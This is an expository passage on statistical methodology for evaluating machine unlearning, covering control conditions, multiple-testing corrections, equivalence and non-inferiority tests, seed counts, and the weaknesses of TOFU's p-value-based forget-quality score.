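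In the seed study, the adjacent score fell while MT-Bench barely changed, which fits damage from forgetting better than a general decline. This is only indirect evidence, because Ko and colleagues had no control condition. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) list a missing or inadequate control first in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. They say that conclusions about an intervention should be tentative if the study cannot separate the intervention's effect from other changes over time.

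Three controls would each rule out a different explanation:

| Control | What it does | What an equally large drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Matched fine-tuning | Trains normally on harmless text instead of the forget set, with the same retain set, learning rate and number of steps | Further training is enough to cause the damage |
| Harmless forget set | Runs the same unlearning method on harmless text | The method causes the damage whatever it removes |
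| Random perturbation | Changes the weights or activations by the same amount in a random direction | Any change of that size causes the damage |

For matched fine-tuning, each control run should start from the same original model as one unlearning run and stop after the same number of steps. Both runs must also use the same prompts, limit on answer length and judge. Grading all the answers together in random order prevents a change in the judge from affecting only one group.

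In K-Bench, Yu and colleagues compared methods that edit a model's activations with a random perturbation of the same size and no particular target. A random change may be too mild a control, because many directions hardly affect a model's answers, while training finds directions that do. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) compares ways of choosing where to edit a language model, including a random choice made without looking at the outcomes.

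The analyst then has to compare the unlearned models with the control models directly. Suppose five unlearning runs lower the score by 1.0 point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and five control runs lower it by 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference between the groups is only 0.4 points, and Welch's test gives it a p-value of about 0.4, so these results don't show that forgetting caused the damage. Yet if each group is tested separately against the original model's score, the unlearning drop is significant (p = 0.03) and the control drop is not (p = 0.17). Makin and Orban de Xivry describe inferring a difference between groups from separate tests like these as a very common mistake.

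An experiment on image classifiers shows how much the choice of control can change the conclusion. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, tested whether altering the training images in calculated directions helps unlearning. They chose a simpler control for each claimed benefit before looking at the final comparison. Compared with ordinary training on the retain set, the altered images met the criterion for preserving accuracy in only one of three seeds. They also found that the public code's changes to the labels were too small for the computer's number format to record, so the labels had not changed.

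Researchers could also add a control for the latent set by running the same search against models fine-tuned on harmless data. If the search found equally bad answers from those models, the low latent scores would not be evidence of damage from unlearning.

### Running many tests

With a cut-off of 0.05, one test of a harmless method has a 5% chance of a false positive. Twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). Statisticians call this second probability the family-wise error rate, where a family is a group of tests considered together. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe how researchers scanned a dead salmon during a "mentalising" task and found active voxels in its brain, which disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests.

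An unlearning experiment with two methods, two sets of prompts and three judges already involves twelve tests. The simplest way to correct for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests, here giving 0.05 / 12, or about 0.0042. It keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, but can miss real damage.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results declared significant. It works as follows:

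1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Declare that result and all those above it significant.

Here are the eight smallest p-values from an invented experiment with twelve tests:

| Rank | Method, prompts, judge | p-value | Limit |
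|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, adjacent, judge 1 | 0.001 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | A, adjacent, judge 2 | 0.003 | 0.0083 |
| 3 | A, adjacent, judge 3 | 0.014 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | A, general, judge 1 | 0.016 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | B, adjacent, judge 1 | 0.019 | 0.0208 |
| 6 | A, general, judge 2 | 0.030 | 0.0250 |
| 7 | A, general, judge 3 | 0.041 | 0.0292 |
| 8 | B, adjacent, judge 2 | 0.045 | 0.0333 |

The other four p-values are 0.20 or higher. Eight results are significant without a correction, two with Bonferroni, and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. The fifth-smallest p-value is the largest that meets its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, so the procedure keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values, including the third, which is above its own limit.

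The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under many kinds of positive correlation, which is likely when judges grade the same answers. Still, it is better to average the three judges' scores or choose one judge in advance. That leaves four tests, one for each combination of method and prompts, and prevents anyone from picking the most favourable judge afterwards.

Multiple testing was not the main problem in the running example. The three published p-values, 0.015 to 0.016, are all below the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0167 for three tests. The recalculated p-values for the latent set, with three seeds, would also remain significant after a correction for all six combinations of prompts and judges. Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a wrong sample size or a biased choice of prompts.

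It also does not correct the size of the result a researcher picks out. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes this point about language model rankings, where sorting by score selects for lucky noise as well as ability. The same happens when a paper highlights the most harmful of several unlearning methods.

Multiple-testing corrections also work only if the analyst counts every test, including those that never reach the paper. Fixing the tests in advance makes that count possible. Yu and colleagues pre-registered K-Bench's two families of tests and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to each. A useful plan for an unlearning study would specify the prompts, judge, stopping rule, control, number of seeds and main comparison.

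Such a plan can still allow exploration. The five participants in the neuroscience debate answered "No!" when asked whether researchers should discourage it. Makin and Orban de Xivry point out that researchers can pre-register a repeat experiment after seeing the results of the first. A laboratory could treat the published LLMU results as exploratory, choose one drop to test, and run the unlearning again with new seeds.

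## Testing the claim that unlearning did no damage

Papers on unlearning often claim that a method left the model's other abilities intact. In the repeated LLMU runs, the average MT-Bench score was 6.70 before unlearning and 6.62 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.47. Ko and colleagues describe general performance as largely unaffected. The two averages are close, but the claim also depends on how large a loss the experiment can rule out.

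### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

The paper doesn't state how many runs the standard deviation covers. Suppose it covers three unlearned models, one per seed, and treat the original model's score as fixed. The standard error is then 0.47 / √3, or 0.27, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.80. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.09 points to a loss of 1.25. (This recalculation and the others in this section do not appear in the papers.)

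A loss of that size is plausible. In the main experiment, which trained the model differently, a single run of LLMU lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.700 to 5.076.

A high p-value may reflect only low power. If the three models' scores had varied by 2 points instead of 0.47, the p-value would have been 0.95. That would look more reassuring, although the experiment would have ruled out much less.

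Overlapping error bars don't establish equivalence either. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares eight unlearning procedures on 200 deletion requests. The intervals for several procedures overlap, but the paper notes that overlap by itself doesn't show that the procedures are equivalent or that there are no paired differences.

### Two one-sided tests

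An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter, and the researcher needs strong evidence to reject it. The method comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs about as much of the generic as of the original.

The researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, δ, the largest difference that will count as no practical damage. The standard procedure, called TOST for "two one-sided tests", then tests separately whether the loss is smaller than δ and whether any gain is smaller than δ:

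t for the loss = (δ − loss) / SE

t for the gain = (δ + loss) / SE

Here the loss is the average before unlearning minus the average after it. Each t gives a one-sided p-value, and the TOST p-value is the larger of the two. If the TOST p-value is below 0.05, the researcher can claim equivalence within the margin.

In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) recommend reporting the result as a confidence interval beside the margin. TOST with a cut-off of 0.05 succeeds exactly when the 90% interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its side.

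For the MT-Bench result, with three seeds and a margin of 0.5 points:

1. For the loss, t = (0.5 − 0.08) / 0.271 = 1.55, and with 2 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.13.
2. For the gain, t = (0.5 + 0.08) / 0.271 = 2.14, and the p-value is 0.08.
3. The TOST p-value is the larger one, 0.13.

The result does not establish equivalence within half a point, because the 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.71 points to a loss of 0.87. Equivalence would have required a margin above 0.87 points.

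The standard deviation might instead cover nine runs, three for each seed, as it seems to for the adjacent set. How the analyst counts those runs then decides the result:

| What the standard deviation of 0.47 covers | Standard error | 95% interval for the loss | TOST p, margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seeds | 0.27 | −1.1 to 1.2 | 0.13 |
| Nine runs, grouped by seed | 0.31 | −1.3 to 1.4 | 0.16 |
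| Nine runs, counted as independent | 0.16 | −0.3 to 0.4 | 0.01 |

The middle row assumes that each model scores the same every time. The last row would support a claim of no damage, but only because it treats repeated answers from three models as nine separate unlearning runs. This error, called pseudoreplication, can make a method look safe as well as harmful.

### Testing only for a loss

TOST also requires evidence that the score did not rise by more than the margin. This requirement makes sense for a generic drug, since too high a dose can be dangerous. It also makes sense for the training methods Knopov and Shvai compare, which they want to treat as interchangeable. But few people would object if unlearning improved a model's ordinary answers.

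A non-inferiority test suits damage better than TOST because it tests only for a loss, not for a gain. It succeeds when the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss is below δ. For MT-Bench its p-value is 0.13, the same as for TOST, because the average score fell, which made a loss of δ harder to rule out than a gain that large.

The non-inferiority test has more power than TOST. Suppose LLMU did no damage on average, and models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.47. With three seeds and a margin of 0.5, TOST would confirm this about 15% of the time and the non-inferiority test about 35%, so both would usually fail to show that a harmless method is harmless.

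A laboratory that applies unlearning to the same model repeatedly should compare every version with the original model. If each version only has to score within half a point of the previous one, five rounds could lower the score by as much as 2.5 points without failing a test.

### Choosing the margin

Without a margin, researchers can call almost any loss small. In the main experiment, the MT-Bench score fell by more than half a point after each of LLMU, GAKL (to 5.494) and NPO (to 6.038). Accuracy on ARC-easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 79.9% to 69.2% after LLMU. Ko and colleagues describe the changes on standard benchmarks as only modest, although they note that the MT-Bench score fell most sharply after LLMU.

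Knopov and Shvai base their margin on a choice between two ways of training an image model, one of which is more complicated to implement and tune. They judged that an improvement of less than 0.01 in their accuracy measure would not justify the extra work, so they treated the two methods as equivalent if the difference was smaller than that. They stress that the margin is based on the consequences of a difference, not on what an experiment can detect. They also acknowledge that they set the margin when analysing the data, not beforehand, and so present the comparison only as an illustration.

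Another approach bases the margin on the variation between seeds, on the grounds that users already accept differences of that size. But this rewards unreliable methods, because the more a method's results vary, the more damage it is allowed to do. On the adjacent set, this rule would allow LLMU to lower the score by more than two points.

A margin on the average can also hide severe damage to a few answers. If a model averages 6.7, a loss of 0.5 could mean that every answer became slightly worse, or that about 9% of typical answers turned into gibberish and the rest stayed the same. A separate margin for the share of answers graded 1 would detect the second case.

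The same applies to different kinds of question. The models that lost 0.08 points on MT-Bench lost 2.09 on the adjacent set, so a successful test on MT-Bench would not have shown that unlearning did no damage on adjacent prompts. A general claim of no damage should have to pass a test on every set of prompts. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false claim would have to pass all of them, including the one on the set where the damage is. But requiring every test to pass also gives a harmless method more chances to fail.

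### How many seeds a claim of no damage needs

Knopov and Shvai began with an equivalence test (TOST) that failed. They ran each of their two training methods twice, and the averages differed by less than 0.006, within the margin of 0.01, but the p-value was 0.33. They later calculated that an experiment of this size had about a 3% chance of success, and that reaching 80% power would take twelve runs per method even if the methods were identical.

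Their formula for the number of runs per method, when the true difference is zero, is:

runs = 2 × (standard deviation / δ)² × (1.645 + 1.282)²

This is for 80% power and a cut-off of 0.05. Comparing unlearned models with a fixed original model removes the factor of 2. For small experiments, Knopov and Shvai replace the two constants with slightly larger values from the t-distribution, and advise using at least five runs whatever the formula gives. Applied to MT-Bench, with a standard deviation of 0.47 and no true loss, this gives:

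| Margin | Seeds for TOST | Seeds for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 points | 10 | 8 |
| 0.25 points | 32 | 24 |

A method that does a little damage, but less than the margin allows, needs more seeds than this.

In Knopov and Shvai's case, the standard deviation is so uncertain that the required number of runs could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542. They suggest running a small pilot and using an upper confidence limit for its variance to choose the number of runs. In their simulations, this made experiments much less likely to have too few runs.

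### Two equivalence tests in unlearning

Equivalence tests are still rare in unlearning research. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write that TOST appears to be new to the field, where researchers usually judge similarity by eye. They studied SalUn, a method that updates only the weights that respond most strongly to the forget set, and asked whether choosing weights this way makes any difference. They compared it with updating the same number of randomly chosen weights and with updating all the weights.

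They measured how well a simple classifier, given five examples, could still recognise the forgotten class of images from the model's internal features. Each of the ten classes in a dataset gave one paired difference, averaged over three seeds. The margin was 5 percentage points, slightly more than the standard deviation between seeds, which was about 3 to 4 points. They argue that a smaller difference could not be told apart from noise and would not matter to an attacker.

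On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, recognition was 93.2% with SalUn, 93.9% when updating random weights and 93.6% when updating all weights. TOST established equivalence for every pair, with p-values below 0.001. On CIFAR-100, which has finer categories, the averages were within 2 points of each other, but the TOST p-values were 0.08 to 0.20. For SalUn against updating all weights, the published p-value implies a 90% interval from about 8 points lower to 5 points higher. Ordinary paired tests found no significant differences, so the CIFAR-100 results on this measure established neither a difference nor equivalence.

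Habbati and colleagues treat that result as undecided and estimate that they would need about 40 classes to settle it. A second measure varied less and showed equivalence on both datasets. They also give little weight to another close match on CIFAR-100, where SalUn and a model retrained without the forgotten class both scored 25.5%. An untrained network scored 22.4%, so the measure hardly separated good unlearning from bad.

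That study tested forgetting. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) report results that bear on retention. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on translated passages from historical Dutch literature, then used NPO to make it forget some of the works. A judge rated from 0 to 1 how closely the model's answers resembled the source passages. The margin was 0.1, about half the distance between neighbouring grades.

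On the works the model was supposed to retain, the English score for writing style fell from 0.99 before unlearning to 0.82 after it. The table covers nine measures in each of two languages, and none of the 18 tests established equivalence. (The text describes these as comparisons with the model before fine-tuning, but the table compares the fine-tuned and unlearned models.)

The table's caption says that equivalence is "rejected" when the p-value is above 0.05. This is a mistake, because equivalence is the alternative hypothesis in TOST, and a high p-value means only that the test failed to establish it. For world-building in English, for example, the score fell by 0.08, which is within the margin of 0.1, but the p-value was 0.30, so the true loss could be above or below the margin.

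Showing that a loss exceeds the margin requires running the test in the other direction. When the score has fallen, the p-value of that test is one minus the published p-value. Only 3 of the 18 results pass the usual cut-off on this reversed test, all for word-for-word overlap with the source. The other 15 establish neither equivalence nor a loss above the margin.

Small samples may be the reason. The retain set had about 350 passages, but the p-value of 0.99 for exact matches in English fits a test on only about 10 to 20 answers. With 350 answers, the p-value would have rounded to 1.00. Each language also had only one unlearned model, so the results do not extend to NPO in general.

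### When a high p-value counts as success

*TOFU*, a widely used benchmark, treats a non-significant result as evidence of success. It measures how well a model has forgotten the benchmark's invented authors by comparing it with a reference model that never saw them. For both models, *TOFU* takes each question about those authors and divides the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrased correct answer.

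The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of one model's ratios fall below some value, but only 45% of the other's do, the gap at that value is 0.15. The benchmark uses the test's p-value as its score for forgetting, called forget quality. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass, and higher values are supposed to mean stronger forgetting.

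But the p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the gap. With n questions per model, the standard formula, given for example in *A connective differentiation of textual production in interaction networks* (2014), makes a gap significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n). TOFU has 20 questions per author and three sizes of forget set:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Smallest significant gap | p-value for a gap of 0.15 |
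|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A model with a gap of 0.15 would pass easily on the smallest set and fail on the other two, although it would be equally far from the reference model each time.

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) report such a result in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and redirects a model's internal activations when a question resembles the forget set. On a Llama model with one billion weights, forget quality, which is a p-value, was 0.77 for two authors and 0.0014 for ten. They point out that the larger sample gives the test more power, which lowers every method's p-value. Working backwards from these p-values gives gaps of about 0.15 and 0.19, so the distance from the reference model grew by only about a quarter. With 40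 questions, even a gap of 0.20 would have given a p-value of about 0.40.

Factors other than sample size also affect whether a model passes. In TOFU's experiments, none of the four methods passed on the smallest forget set. Some models passed on a larger one, often after losing much of their general ability. A broken model can also pass by accident. Turani and colleagues found that one competing method reached a p-value of 0.58, but they did not count this as forgetting because its answers were so incoherent.

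The score is also unsuitable for ranking successful methods. If a method worked perfectly and the test's assumptions held, its p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.9 would not be evidence of better forgetting than a score of 0.3.

Reporting the gap with an upper limit would avoid most of these problems. A rough upper limit is the observed gap plus the smallest gap that would be significant. For the method of Turani and colleagues, this is about 0.45 for two authors and 0.33 for ten, so the two-author test is compatible with a larger difference even though its p-value is much better.

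### When a real difference does not matter

With large samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also detects differences too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives an example from credit scoring, where lenders check whether their customers have changed. When the share of men rose from 50% in one sample of 100,000 customers to 50.5% in a later sample of the same size, the test gave a p-value of 0.0015.

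A confidence interval shows both whether a loss is detectable and whether it is tolerable. Here are four possible results with a margin of 0.5 points, using 90% intervals and one-sided tests. The first two are invented, and the others are recalculated with three seeds:

| Result | 90% interval for the loss | Loss detected? | Loss below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise experiment, no visible loss | −0.2 to 0.2 | No | Yes |
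| Precise experiment, small loss | 0.1 to 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| LLMU on MT-Bench | −0.7 to 0.9 | No | Unknown |
| LLMU on the latent set, GPT-4o mini as judge | 3.1 to 4.6 | Yes | No |

Judged by an ordinary significance test, the MT-Bench result would look better than the small loss in the second row, but only the second row shows that the loss is tolerable.

Many definitions of unlearning require the unlearned model to be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set, but a sensitive test can reject even a model that was retrained that way. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, checked this with a small image classifier that had to forget ten pictures. They included two models retrained from scratch without those pictures, one with a different batch size and the other with half as many training steps. Three of the four tests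 they tried distinguished both models from the reference model every time.

Allowing a small difference did not fully solve the problem. Yu and colleagues, in their work on retrain equivalence, also define success as a distance of at most ε from the retrained model. Ribero and colleagues tried a tolerance that lets probabilities differ by about 10%. The test still always rejected the model trained for fewer steps and rejected the one trained with a different batch size 40% of the time, but it never rejected a model unlearned with random labels. If the tolerance is too small for harmless changes in training, the test can thus reject a valid model while passing one that was only approximately unlearned.

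A proposed alternative is to test whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. Both retrained models passed this test every time, as did the random-label method, while three other simple unlearning methods always failed. However, the null hypothesis is that unlearning worked, so a pass again means only that the test found too little evidence of failure. With few samples, even a method that removed none of the data's influence could pass.
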